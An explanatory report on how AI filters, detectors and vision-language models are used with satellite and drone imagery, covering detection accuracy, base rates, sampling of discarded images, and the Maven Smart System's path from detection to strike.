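ESA made a different choice with Φsat-2, a satellite of similar size launched in August 2024. The agency originally planned to process images on board and transmit the results. According to *Φsat-2 begins science phase for AI Earth images* (ESA, 2025), the team decided while setting the satellite up to supply the images as well, because developers can use them to train and improve their software. Sharing them is practical because the satellite collects so few. *The ESA Φsat-2 mission* (Albani, Melega and Longepe, 2026) reports about 12 acquisitions a day, up to 45 minutes of processing, and around 3,000 images open to anyone who registers.

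The change of plan helped one group of developers. In *Onboard Marine Anomaly Detection on Φsat-2*, Szywala, Goudemant and colleagues (2026) describe software they built to spot algae, sediment and oil at sea. It cuts each image into 16,384 square patches, drops those with too little sea, and scores the rest from 0 to 1 by how much they differ from normal water. The satellite was not yet in orbit, so the team trained the software on simulated images. When they ran it on two real images, it marked large areas of ordinary sea as anomalous.

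The program was running correctly. Its output in a copy of the satellite's computing environment differed from a reference run on an ordinary server in only 0.04% of pixels. But this test did not check whether the answers were right. The team then retrained the program on 16 real images. On eight others, it found 89% of the anomalous patches and raised no false alarms. The team had dropped oil spills from the exercise after the first version found less than 3% of the oil patches in simulation. As of October 2026, they had not yet uploaded the new version. If the satellite had sent down only anomaly scores, the team might have noticed a suspicious number of alarms, but they would have had no real images to retrain on.

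### Ranking, cueing and storage

Szywala and colleagues intend their scores partly for ranking, so that the satellite transmits the oddest images first. When a satellite's memory is full, ranking can have the same effect as deletion. If a satellite takes 300 images between ground stations and can transmit only 100, the other 200 have to wait. If it takes another 300 before the next station, the lowest-ranked images may be deleted to free memory before they are ever sent.

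A detection can also direct another sensor to look at the same place, which is called cueing. This already happens in American intelligence. In Via Satellite's *NGA Embraces AI to Help Manage Increase in Data* (2025), Whitworth says AI models have led to some automated collection, so the agency is "keeping custodies of some things that we didn't use to keep custody of". He gives no examples or numbers. In civilian work, JPL planned to begin a test later in 2025 in which one satellite's findings direct the satellites that follow it. Castro Traba and colleagues propose that a ship without a partner should trigger a third picture with no involvement from the ground.

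The link between such satellites carries little data. Chien and colleagues describe commercial relays that handle notifications of a few kilobytes per second, "knowledge not data". The second satellite therefore acts on something like "ship, at these coordinates", without an image to check it against. Its own picture may then expose a false alarm, which is an advantage of cueing, but if the first satellite misses a ship, nothing tells the second to look. Over time, the archive can also fill up with images of places where software has already found something, leaving fewer examples of what it missed for training the next detector.

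On the ground, NGA keeps a great deal of data. Whitworth said in May 2025 that it stored more than 290 petabytes in Amazon's cloud, equivalent to 290 million one-gigabyte images. In AFCEA's *Terabytes From Space* (2025), he says he doesn't want images "falling on the cutting room floor". Storing an image doesn't mean that anyone has looked at it, but unlike with a deleted image, someone can still open it later or run better software on it.

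### "Machine-generated GEOINT"

In some cases at NGA, software also writes the report. In June 2025 Whitworth told a conference in Washington that the agency now puts a standard frame around these reports, with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). He said that "no human hands" were involved in the template or in sending the reports out, Breaking Defense reported. He wanted readers, including military commanders, the defence secretary and the president, to know what they were looking at so that they could "possibly ask additional questions".

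The label includes a matrix that shows whether a machine did the "exploitation", meaning the reading of the image, or only the dissemination. If an analyst identified a missile launcher and software only formatted and sent the report, a person has still read the image. Whitworth's phrase "100 percent machine-generated" applies only when software did both and nobody read the image. Software also fills in the label, based on what the product contains.

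NGA would not release an example of the label or its full text, so it is harder to say what the label leaves out. The published description doesn't mention an error rate, a threshold, the model version, or how many images the software rejected in making the product. A commander who reads "machine-generated" therefore knows to be careful but can't tell how careful to be. If the software finds no launcher, there may be no report to label.

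Evidence about the practice in 2026 is scarce, so it is unclear whether NGA still uses the label or on how many products. Markham's testimony in March doesn't mention it. Neither does Breaking Defense's *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT* (2026), which covers the first major speech by Whitworth's successor, Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp. Bredenkamp said in May that the agency was still finalising a framework for its use of AI.

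Officials mostly describe automation as help for analysts. Markham said that change-detection and pattern-recognition tools do about 30% of "basic analytic work", freeing people for harder problems. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes machines that "liberate analysts". Bredenkamp said that AI "does not replace human judgment" and that humans stay in the loop "on decisions that matter the most". Whitworth thought that for targeting, warnings and navigation safety, a human might need to double-check the model.

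These statements could be true even if some products are fully automatic, as long as those products are a small share of the output or concern minor matters. NGA has not said what that share is. Its plans point towards more automation. Its list of future contracts includes research meant to speed up a move to "autonomous, predictive" intelligence, although the same sentence also mentions tools for analysts. The tools also have limits. Vance (2026), in *NGA Launches CSO Seeking AI-Powered Global Foundation GEOINT Change Detection Solutions*, reports that identifying significant changes in the world for the agency's maps is still labour-intensive.

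A promise of human oversight for the most important decisions does not specify who or what selects the images used to make them, and nobody can know whether a discarded image mattered without looking at it.

### Looking through the discards

Whitworth told the audience described in the Via Satellite report that what keeps him up at night is "the responsibility of not missing something". With a filter, as with the solar-farm drone's alerts, people can catch the false positives but not the misses, because the missed images are discarded along with those that really were empty. A filter that misses a lot can therefore look excellent to its users.

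The remedy is to have people review a random sample of the discarded images. Suppose a filter has discarded 10 million images, and reviewers examine a random 3,000 and find none that it should have kept. That is reassuring, but at a 95% confidence level, the filter could still have wrongly discarded up to about 10,000 images.

Let *p* be the share of discarded images that the filter should have kept. The chance that one random image is a correct discard is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all 3,000 are is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 3,000 times. To find the highest share that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, set that chance to 5%:

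(1 − *p*)^3,000 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.001

If a sample of 3,000 contains no misses, the miss rate could thus be as high as about 0.1%, at 95% confidence. Among 10 million discarded images, that would mean up to about 10,000 misses, though there may be far fewer or none. Statisticians estimate this upper limit as about 3 ÷ *n* for a sample of *n* with no misses, a shortcut called the rule of three.

Whether 0.1% is good depends on how common the wanted objects are. If the filter forwarded 40,000 images that showed one and discarded another 10,000, it missed a fifth of the images that mattered. If it forwarded 10 million and discarded the same 10,000, it missed only about one in a thousand.

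To lower the limit from 10,000 misses to 100, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 images and find no misses. At 30 seconds an image, that would take 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person, compared with 25 hours for the sample of 3,000. Reviewers also miss objects, and if they miss half of those in the images they check, the limit from the smaller sample doubles to 20,000.

An overall miss rate can also be low when the filter often fails on one kind of image. Suppose 1% of the discarded images show snow, which the filter tends to mistake for cloud. A random sample of 3,000 will include only about 30 of them. Even if all 30 were discarded correctly, the miss rate over snow could still be almost 10%, or about 9,500 images out of 100,000. Anyone worried about snow has to sample those images separately. It also makes sense to sample heavily among images that scored just below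 the threshold, where misses are often most common. Some of the sample should still come from images with very low scores, because an unfamiliar type of vehicle may well end up there.

An agency that stores its rejected images on the ground can sample them at any time, but software in orbit has to select the sample before it deletes anything. If the satellite used to send down every image, a sample of 3,000 out of 10 million is a trivial 0.03% of what it sent before. If it sends only detections, the audit would take 60 times as much bandwidth as its regular work, because 3,000 images at a gigabyte each come to 3 terabytes, while 10 million reports of 5 kilobytes each come to 50 gigabytes.

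A system like Dynamic Targeting needs another method, since a cancelled picture leaves nothing to sample. Its operators could have the satellite occasionally ignore the cloud forecast, at random, and take the picture anyway, though most of those pictures would show clouds.

NRO promises rigorous testing and continuous monitoring of its AI, and its director, Chris Scolese, wants to verify that a model's outputs are correct. NGA has begun accrediting models and had approved two by May 2025. Both efforts are worthwhile, but in describing them neither agency mentions sampling what the software has rejected, and checking a model's reports will not reveal a launcher that the model failed to report.

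## How software recognises objects, and how often it is wrong

Most of the filters and reports described so far depend on a detector. Engineers build one from images in which people have already drawn a box around every lorry, ship or aircraft. They adjust a neural network until its boxes nearly match the ones people drew. Whitworth says in GovCIO Media's *NGA Eyes Multimodal AI in Next Phase of Geospatial Analysis* that NGA uses labelled data to produce a model, then runs new images through it to produce detections that people can use.

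### From pixels to a list of objects

An overhead image is usually too large for the network to process at once, and shrinking it would make small objects too small to recognise. If an image 4,000 pixels wide were shrunk to 1,024, a car of 9 by 4 pixels would become about 2 by 1. So the software cuts the image into tiles. *Explore Intrinsic Geometry for Query-based Tiny and Oriented Object Detector* (2026) uses a common setting, squares 1,024 pixels wide that overlap by 200. Any object up to 200 pixels across then appears whole in at least one tile. At half a metre per pixel, that covers objects up to 100 metres long, but a 300-metre tanker may be cut in every tile it touches. Some systems also process the full image. SIREN, a program for counting damaged buildings after disasters, runs its building detector on the full image and again on enlarged tiles where houses are crowded together (Gupta,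 Huang and colleagues, *Neurosymbolic disaster assessment from satellite imagery*, 2026).

The network next turns each tile into features, which are numbers that describe patterns. It slides a small grid of weights across the pixels, multiplies each pixel by the weight on top of it and adds up the results. A 3-by-3 grid with −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and +1 on the right gives zero over plain tarmac and a large number at the left edge of a white car. Later layers do the same to the output of earlier ones, so they can respond to combinations of edges, such as the outline of a wing. A training program sets the weights. Over thousands of images, it measures how far the network's boxes are from the labelled ones and changes every weight slightly to reduce the gap. Deeper layers usually output coarser grids. After an eightfold reduction, a small car takes up about one cell, so many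 detectors combine the coarse layers with finer ones.

The network uses the features to propose boxes where an object might be, then corrects their position and size. Boxes in overhead images often need an angle as well. A lorry 10 metres long and 2.5 metres wide, parked diagonally, fills only about a third of an upright box drawn around it, and the rest is tarmac and parts of the next lorry. *OBB-PBD* (2026) lists several detectors that deal with this, including Oriented R-CNN, which proposes tilted boxes from the start.

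Each box gets a score for every class on the detector's list, for example 0.70 for lorry, 0.20 for bus and 0.05 for ship. Engineers set the list before training, so if it has no class for combine harvesters, the detector can only label one as something else or miss it. The software then discards detections that score below the threshold.

One lorry usually attracts several boxes, especially where two tiles overlap. To find the duplicates, the software measures how far two boxes coincide, a quantity called intersection over union (IoU):

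IoU = area that both boxes cover ÷ area that at least one of them covers

Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that don't touch have an IoU of 0. The software keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box of that class whose IoU with it exceeds a limit, often around 0.5, and repeats this with the highest-scoring box that remains. It counts one lorry twice if the limit is too high, and may miss a lorry parked close to another if the limit is too low.

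Each box's position is still measured from the edge of its tile. If a tile starts at pixel 1,648 of the image and the box's centre is 300 pixels further in, the object is at pixel 1,948, or 974 metres from the image's left edge if each pixel covers half a metre. The software then uses the metadata to convert this position to a latitude and longitude, which include any error from the camera's angle and the terrain model. "You can detect all you want", Whitworth said, but an analyst who doesn't know precisely where the object is has a problem.

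For video, the software also joins detections from successive frames into a track. A simple tracker predicts each object's next position from its last position and speed, pairs the prediction with the nearest new box of the same class, and keeps an unpaired track for a few frames in case the object reappears. Project Maven's first software, which the Pentagon sent to Somalia in 2017, assessed every frame separately. Its boxes flickered on and off, and the analysts soon stopped using it, according to Katrina Manson, who wrote a 2026 book on Maven and was interviewed in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026).

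A tracker can reduce the flicker by showing an object only after the detector has found it in, say, at least three of the last five frames. An object that the detector finds in 70% of frames passes this test about 84% of the time, while a false detection that appears at random in 10% of frames passes less than 1% of the time. But these figures assume that mistakes in different frames are unrelated, and a detector that mistakes a rock for a crouching man in one frame will often do so in all five.

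### Precision, recall and average precision

To test a detector, researchers run it on labelled images that they kept out of its training. They usually count a detection as correct if it has the right class and an IoU of at least 0.5 with a labelled box. Two ratios follow:

precision = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives)

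Precision is the share of detections that are right, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. The overlap rule penalises the same position error more heavily for small objects. If a box is the right size but two pixels off in both directions, its overlap score (IoU) is 0.86 for a ship of 200 by 30 pixels and 0.24 for a car of 9 by 4. The test therefore counts the ship as found but the car as a miss and its box as a false alarm, although a person looking at the screen would probably accept both boxes.

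Raising the threshold generally increases precision and lowers recall, so researchers often combine all thresholds into one number, average precision (AP). They sort the detections by score, go down the list, and note the precision so far each time they reach a correct one:

AP = sum of the precisions at each correct detection ÷ number of real objects

Suppose an image contains four tanks and the detector returns five boxes. Ranked from highest score to lowest, the boxes are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. The precision at the three correct boxes is 1, 1 and 0.75, and the missed tank counts as zero, so AP is 2.75 ÷ 4, or 0.69. Scoring programs often smooth the precision values first, which changes the result slightly. Averaging AP over all classes gives the mean average precision. Some papers also average over stricter overlap thresholds. *LOGOS* (2026), for example, uses ten thresholds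 from 0.5 to 0.95, which gives a lower figure for the same detector than 0.5 alone.

Average precision (AP) depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score would leave it unchanged, so a high AP is no evidence that a detection scored 0.9 has a 90% chance of being right. AP also covers thresholds that nobody will use. The user of a detector has to pick one threshold, and the best choice depends on the question. SIREN, for example, uses one threshold to count blocked roads and another to decide whether a particular building has a clear road nearby.

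### Why most alarms can be false

A detector can misjudge very few of the places it examines and still produce mostly false alarms if real targets are rare among them (a low base rate). Suppose it examines 1,000,000 candidate places, of which 100 contain a real target. At one threshold, it finds 90% of the targets (its recall) and raises a false alarm at 0.1% of the other places. At a stricter threshold, it finds 70% of the targets and raises a false alarm at 0.01% of the other places.

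| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 90 | 70 |
| Targets missed | 10 | 30 |
| False alarms | about 1,000 | about 100 |
| Share of alarms that are right | about 8% | about 41% |

With the looser threshold, the detector correctly ignores 99.9% of the 999,900 empty places, but the other 0.1% produce about 1,000 false alarms, so roughly eleven out of twelve alarms are wrong. If a person needs a minute to check each alarm, checking them all takes about 18 hours. The stricter threshold cuts this to under three hours, but the software misses 20 more targets.

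Precision therefore depends on both the detector and the place where it is used. If 10,000 of the million candidates were real, the looser threshold would produce 9,000 correct alarms and 990 false ones, so about 90% of alarms would be right with the same software. Test images tend to be crowded. DOTA, the standard collection of labelled aerial images, had 188,282 objects in 2,806 images in its first version, an average of 67 per image. A detector searching empty desert for a few launchers will usually have much lower precision than it had in such a test.

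### Test results on aerial images

*ABBSPO* (2025) reports results on DOTA for several detectors, all trained on the same images and tested on 458 others. Oriented R-CNN had a mean AP of 72.1 out of 100 at an IoU of 0.5, but its scores varied widely between classes. It scored 90.8 for tennis courts, 89.3 for both planes and ships, 84.9 for large vehicles, 68.6 for small vehicles, 53.8 for bridges and 46.8 for helicopters. Tennis courts have standard dimensions and painted lines, which probably helps. Another detector, Oriented RepPoints, did worse overall, at 69.9, but better on small vehicles, at 75.0. Someone who wanted to find cars and compared only the averages could therefore choose the wrong detector.

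These scores also come from test images in the same collection as the training images, so they measure how well a detector does on familiar material, which is easier to recognise.

### Models that answer questions about images

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and answers in text. It can handle a request that no engineer planned for, such as counting the destroyed homes near a blocked road. But it can give a number or a description without showing which part of the image it used.

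In *RRS-10K*, the largest recent test on military sites, Lai, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked 43 models questions about 10,738 overhead images of airfields, ports, barracks, radar stations and similar places. Most questions offered four answers, so guessing would get about 25% of those right.

| Task | Best model | Average of 43 models |
|---|---|---|
| Tell whether an object is present | 86.8% | 50.3% |
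| Count objects | 63.5% | 40.9% |
| Draw a box around a described object | 49.9% | 4.7% |
| Avoid agreeing that an absent facility is there | 99.4% | 83.5% |
| Tell what a site is used for | 66.7% | 28.7% |

The averages include some models built for reading documents, which failed at almost everything, so the column of best results is more informative. Even in that column, drawing a box was the hardest task. GPT-5.4 led with 49.9%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 25.8%, while Gemini 3 Flash, the best model overall, scored zero. That zero may mean the model wrote its coordinates in a format the scoring program couldn't read. But *GeoSolver* (2026) found a similar weakness in commercial models on other overhead images, where their average overlap with the correct box was typically below 15%. GeoSolver's own model, trained for such images, achieved an IoU of at least 0.75 on 68.2% of the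 questions in one collection. *OBB-PBD* notes that scores for finding a described object aren't directly comparable with a detector's AP.

Gupta and colleagues compared two newer general models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, with SIREN, which uses a detector to find buildings and ordinary code to count them. They used pairs of satellite images from before and after 15 disasters. SIREN made smaller counting errors than either general model on all eight questions. For destroyed homes, its average error was 0.37 buildings per image pair, compared with 0.49 for Claude. SIREN had a large advantage because its developers had trained it on 4,627 image pairs from the same disasters, while the general models had no training for the task. On disasters outside SIREN's training data, the team compared it only with older specialised models. The team estimated that answering all eight questions for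 100 square kilometres takes SIREN about 1.6 minutes, Claude an hour and a half, and GPT-6.1 Sol four hours.

A count can also be correct when the software has picked some of the wrong buildings. If it misses three destroyed houses and includes three intact ones, the total is right, but a rescue team using its list would visit three wrong addresses. With SIREN, an analyst can look up which buildings went into a total. The researchers also tried asking Claude to list the buildings before counting them, but it counted most accurately when they asked only for the number, so its most accurate counts were also the hardest to check.

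These models often miscount objects in ordinary photographs too. In *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact number for 51% of photographs containing 8 to 80 objects, with an average error of 3.2 objects. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the exact number for 24%, with an average error of 7.0. Asking the models to reason step by step made almost no difference.

Models also describe objects that aren't there. *Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows a model describing a swing with a triangular roof and a hanging seat where there was nothing like it. In another example, the model missed vehicles entering a car park. The description of the swing is detailed enough to sound like a careful observation, and a reader who receives only the text can't tell that it is false.

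Tests can catch such inventions only if they include images without the object. *Exploiting answer-invariant redundancies in satellite imagery for efficient VLM inference on edge* (2026) keeps such images in its counting test for this reason. In RRS-10K, several models scored very well on misleading questions, but a model can do this by tending to answer no. Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking had the top score on those questions, 99.4%, but scored only 51.5% on ordinary questions about whether an object was present. GPT-5.4 scored 88.7% on the misleading questions and 85.7% on the ordinary ones, so it is probably better at telling what is in the picture.

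### Project Maven's record

Figures for military software are scarcer and harder to interpret. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a report that Maven's first algorithm identified people, vehicles and buildings with about 80% accuracy a week after combat trials began. Two reviews of Manson's book suggest that early results were much worse. *Point, click, destroy* (2026) mentions clouds labelled as flying school buses, and *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) says that more than half of the early detections were wrong.

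Both accounts could be accurate. If the software finds 80 of the 100 people and vehicles in view but also raises 100 false alarms, a programme manager can truthfully report that it found 80% of them, even though an operator sees that 56% of its 180 detections are wrong.

The best-known comparison with people comes from press reports in 2024. In tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. That result is now out of date, because NGA uses many more models and tailors them to different situations. The percentages also don't show how many false alarms there were.

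Officials' later figures mostly concern volume and speed. NGA had stored a billion detections by mid-2025, according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, and its models were working nearly five times faster by that November. Neither figure measures how many detections were correct. The most useful error figure comes from Manson's book, which reports that Maven still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after its deployment in Ukraine. That rate would produce 1,000 false detections over 100 square kilometres, the same number as in the worked example with the looser threshold. Calculating precision would also require the number of correct detections.

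Software has sometimes done better than people. Just before one American drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd who had walked into view. When the Maven team ran the software on the same video, it found the man in less than a second. In an early raid, it also found someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. But the shepherd's video was an obvious one to test because a person had been slow with it, so it can't show how often the software would have been slower than a person, or how often it would have mistaken a bush for a person.

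### Where the errors come from

Unfamiliar terrain has the largest measured effect on accuracy in Manson's reporting. Models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The people looked much the same, but the models had been trained on pictures where the background was usually yellow, and the features they relied on no longer distinguished a person from the surroundings. Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’* reports that Maven's accuracy can also drop below 30% in deserts such as western Iraq, where weather can change the landscape abruptly.

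In Ukraine, Maven's models had to handle snow and Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. Manson says in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that engineers gathered more satellite images and retrained the models overnight. Training one algorithm could take 10,000 accurately labelled images, and the project narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine. At sea, spray on a drone boat's lens could interrupt its tracking of a ship. Manson says automatic target recognition has not yet worked well on the naval drones the US is developing. Some manufacturers prefer their own vision software, though as Manson understands it, they have trained it on much less data than Maven's.

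Missing labels can cause errors that look like the detector's fault. Specialists in reading aerial images labelled the DOTA collection, according to *A comprehensive overview of deep learning models for object detection from videos/images* (2026), but many small objects were left out. *FGAA-FPN* (2026) reports that a later version added one new class and labels for objects of 10 pixels or less, which raised the total from 188,282 to 403,318 without any new images. More than half of the labelled objects in the new version had therefore been unlabelled in the old one. A network trained on the old labels would learn to treat many tiny cars as background. If the old labels were used for testing, a detector that found such a car would normally lose points for a false alarm.

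Pierson (2026), a former director for analysis at NGA, adds in *Sensing the Threat* that negative examples often matter as much as positive ones. A network that has seen thousands of missile launchers but few fuel tankers and crane lorries has had little chance to learn to tell them apart. Pierson considers the technology mature and wants software to do the first search by default, but acknowledges that identification good enough for targeting requires engineers to keep updating the labels as opponents modify their equipment.

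The same confidence score can also mean different things in different places, as it did in the mountain-search tests. This can be partly due to the base rate, the share of candidates that are real targets. Suppose engineers have checked that 90% of detections scored 0.9 are right, odds of 9 to 1, in a region where one candidate in 100 is a real target. In a region where only one candidate in 10,000 is real, those odds fall about a hundredfold, to 0.09 to 1, so a detection scored 0.9 has about an 8% chance of being right. This holds even if the targets and everything else look the same in both regions. Pierson writes that there is limited doctrine for handling such scores, so an analyst may have little official guidance on how far to trust a 0.9.

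### Decoys and altered images

An opponent can cause more errors by hiding real equipment, setting out decoys or changing how objects look to a camera. Newswav says decoys are known to hinder Maven but gives no figure for their effect. Pierson warns that deception can quickly make a model outdated if its training images aren't updated.

Suppose that, in the base-rate example, the army adds 200 decoys to its 100 real launchers, and the detector can't tell them apart. With the looser threshold, it reports 90 real launchers, 180 decoys and about 1,000 other false alarms, so the share of alarms that are right falls only from 8% to 7%. With the stricter threshold, it reports 70 launchers, 140 decoys and 100 other false alarms, and the share falls from 41% to 23%. The drop is larger because the stricter threshold removes most rocks and lorries but keeps decoys as often as real launchers. A person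 shown the same image may also be fooled. Another kind of sensor can help if the decoy copies only the launcher's appearance.

Lai and colleagues tested models on altered images, adding random speckle to some pictures and covering parts of others. The best model on the speckled pictures answered 80% of questions correctly, and the best on the partly covered ones answered 83%. The averages across models were 54% and 56% respectively. Measuring how much of the error the damage caused would require the models' answers to the same questions about clean copies. Random damage is also a milder test than deliberate changes, since an opponent would choose the ones that do the most harm.

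### Recognising an object and judging its use

A detector can identify an object correctly and still leave the important question unanswered. Pierson notes that knowing an object is a tank is often enough for an analyst, whereas targeting may require telling a T-72 from a T-90. Software can tell the two tanks apart with more pixels and better labels, because they look different. But a barracks and a school may both be long buildings around an open yard that differ in who uses them, so a score of 0.99 for "building" is no evidence of which one it is.

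The best model in Lai and colleagues' test answered 66.7% of the questions about a site's use correctly, and GPT-5.4 answered 39.7%. The small model Phi-3-Vision scored only 26.7% on these questions, but 96.8% on whether a site was civilian, military or both. The higher score may be misleading, because the whole collection consists of military-related images. If most of the correct answers are "military", a model that nearly always gives this answer will score very well, but it will be dangerous in a city because it will label civilian sites as military.

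SIREN's predictions include residential use, which Gupta and colleagues write that software has to infer from a building's appearance and surroundings. SIREN was trained on labels from American building inventories and tags in OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers edit, so it learned what buildings listed as homes tend to look like. This works for ordinary houses, but if soldiers move into one and its roof and garden stay the same, nothing in the picture taken before the disaster would change SIREN's prediction.

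The reliability of the results also depends on the base rate, or how common each type of building is. Suppose a city has 20 barracks and 300 schools, and software recognises 90% of the barracks but mistakes 10% of the schools for barracks. It will label 18 barracks and 30 schools as barracks, so most of the buildings on its list will be schools. Studying the same images of roofs more closely may not distinguish the two. Watching the buildings for several days might, if children arrive in the morning and leave in the afternoon. A current record of who occupies each building or a call to someone who lives nearby might also distinguish them.

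## How a detection leads to a strike

A list that mixes schools with barracks causes harm only when someone acts on it. The US military increasingly uses the Maven Smart System to get from such a list to an attack. This software puts reports from many sensors on one map and lets staff choose a target, pick a weapon and order the strike from the same screen. The process can be much shorter for small attack drones in Ukraine. The pilot marks a vehicle on the drone's video, and software steers the drone into it during the last few seconds. With Maven, several people may handle a target after the last person who looked at the picture, while a single drone pilot watches the video closely until the radio link fails.

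### The Maven Smart System, step by step

Project Maven trains the models that find objects. People use those detections, along with much other data, on the Maven Smart System, a platform built by the data company Palantir. The version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

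The table shows the steps one target goes through in the system. The steps come from that explainer and from a March 2026 demonstration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. The last column is partly inferred from what each step requires.

| Step | What happens | Does a person see the original image? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor feeds | Drones, satellites, radars and other sources send in data | Only if someone is watching that feed |
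| Detection | Software puts a yellow box around a possible target | Yes, with the box on it, if an analyst opens the feed |
| Fusion | Software combines the detection with other reports on a map | Not necessarily, since the map can show a symbol |
| Nomination | A user confirms the label and proposes the object as a target | Yes, if the user checks the label against the picture |
| Weapon pairing | Software ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could hit it | No, the ranking needs only the location and type of target |
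| Approval | An officer orders the strike | Only if the officer opens it |
| Damage assessment | Sensors look at the place again | A person may see a new image, taken after the strike |

An analyst has the best chance to catch a mistake when validating the software's label, a step CSIS describes as quick and straightforward. In Stanley's demonstration, quoted in DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026), moving an object on the screen into the targeting workflow took a "left click, right click, left click." The picture can be on the screen without anyone studying it. One officer in Katrina Manson's book on Maven, quoted by Kraus, described rapidly agreeing with the software: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

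After nomination, staff can work mostly with an entry containing coordinates and a label. The approving officer can presumably still open the image, since the system keeps everything in one place, but CSIS mentions no rule requiring the officer to do so.

Fusion can make a weak detection much stronger. In the earlier example, one place in 10,000 holds a launcher, and only about 8% of the detector's alarms are right. Suppose a radio receiver picks up military signals at half of all real launchers and at 1% of other places. A signal from the same spot as an alarm multiplies the odds by 50, raising the chance that the launcher is real to about 82%. But if the second report comes from an analyst repeating the first detection, it adds no information, and the chance is still about 8%. On a map, both cases can look like two sources agreeing. The software also has to judge whether two reports concern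 the same object, which gets harder when each location is off by tens of metres.

To pair a weapon with a target, the system compares factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. For example, a jet 120 kilometres away flying at 900 kilometres per hour needs eight minutes to arrive, so a rocket launcher within range will probably rank first on time. But the jet's crew may be able to look at the target through their own camera before releasing a bomb, whereas a satellite-guided rocket flies to the coordinates it received. Choosing the faster weapon can therefore remove the last chance for someone to look at the target. The Department of War describes an exercise in which a rocket artillery unit received targeting data through Maven while practising loading its launcher onto a transport plane. A crew in that position has to rely entirely on what others saw of the target.

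Stanley said staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. This process was slow, and copying coordinates by hand can cause errors. It also gave more people a reason to look at each target, although nobody seems to have measured how often they caught a mistake.

The last step, damage assessment, can start the process again. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), the system can review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes. A damage report can show that a building has collapsed or a vehicle has burned, but this is not evidence that it was a legitimate target, so a strike based on a wrong label will still count as a success.

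### From a drone-video project to a permanent programme

Project Maven began with drone video in 2017. Google helped at first but withdrew after employees protested, and Palantir became the main industry partner. In 2020 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing the Maven Smart System for targeting.

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the corps developed it. In the best-known result, about 20 people in exercises matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000. The reduction in staff is large even allowing for the differences between an exercise and a war, and for the engineers and image labellers whom that figure probably leaves out. The longer-term goal, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, is to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour.

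The first large test in war came in Ukraine in 2022. The 18th Airborne Corps sent Ukrainian forces "points of interest", avoiding the word "target" because the United States didn't want to appear to be fighting Russia. Each point often included a time, an elevation and a slightly imprecise location, and Ukrainians decided whether to fire. The corps sent 70 targets on some days and 267 on its busiest, as Kraus recounts from Manson's book.

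The system has since spread quickly. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) describes a five-year, $480 million contract for users at five regional and functional commands. A year later the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025) reported 20,000 active users in May 2025. A Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) said there were about 50,000 by January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September.

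On 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make the Maven Smart System a programme of record by the end of September. This status gives a programme its own line in the defence budget, and an analyst quoted in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) said it is as permanent as a Pentagon programme can get. The order also moved responsibility for the system from NGA, the imagery agency, to Stanley's office. The Pentagon renamed that office the Super Intelligence Office in November, according to Newsroom America. Vincent (2026) reports in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* that authorised Marines at every level could get accounts from 1 October, but doesn't say whether the Pentagon met its September deadline for the whole programme.

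In his memo, Feinberg promises rigorous testing and clear accountability. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that the new status could also lead the military to start directing attacks from the platform, instead of generating targets there and handing them to people for review, and called that change "a big deal".

### Language models and the war in Iran

Maven's first models only found objects in images. Since late 2024, Palantir has also offered language models on classified networks, starting with Anthropic's Claude. A former Maven technology chief told Manson that such models can take in thousands of detections, look for patterns over time and suggest courses of action. CSIS describes a Palantir example in which an AI assistant answers questions about detections brought into the system from an outside program.

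An assistant that works from a table of detections has no image to check, so it can repeat the detector's mistakes. If the table lists a crane lorry as a missile launcher, the assistant may write a fluent paragraph about a launcher near a bridge. A commander who reads only that paragraph cannot see the vehicle, as an analyst could when looking at the detector's yellow box on the image.

How much Claude contributed in Iran is uncertain. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* cites a Washington Post report, based on unnamed sources, that Maven with Claude "suggested hundreds of targets", supplied coordinates and ranked them by importance. A Central Command spokesman, quoted in an article that Jewish World Review reposted, described a more modest role in which AI screens incoming data and analysts do the verification. The two accounts could both be true,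 since screening a large amount of data can yield hundreds of suggestions.

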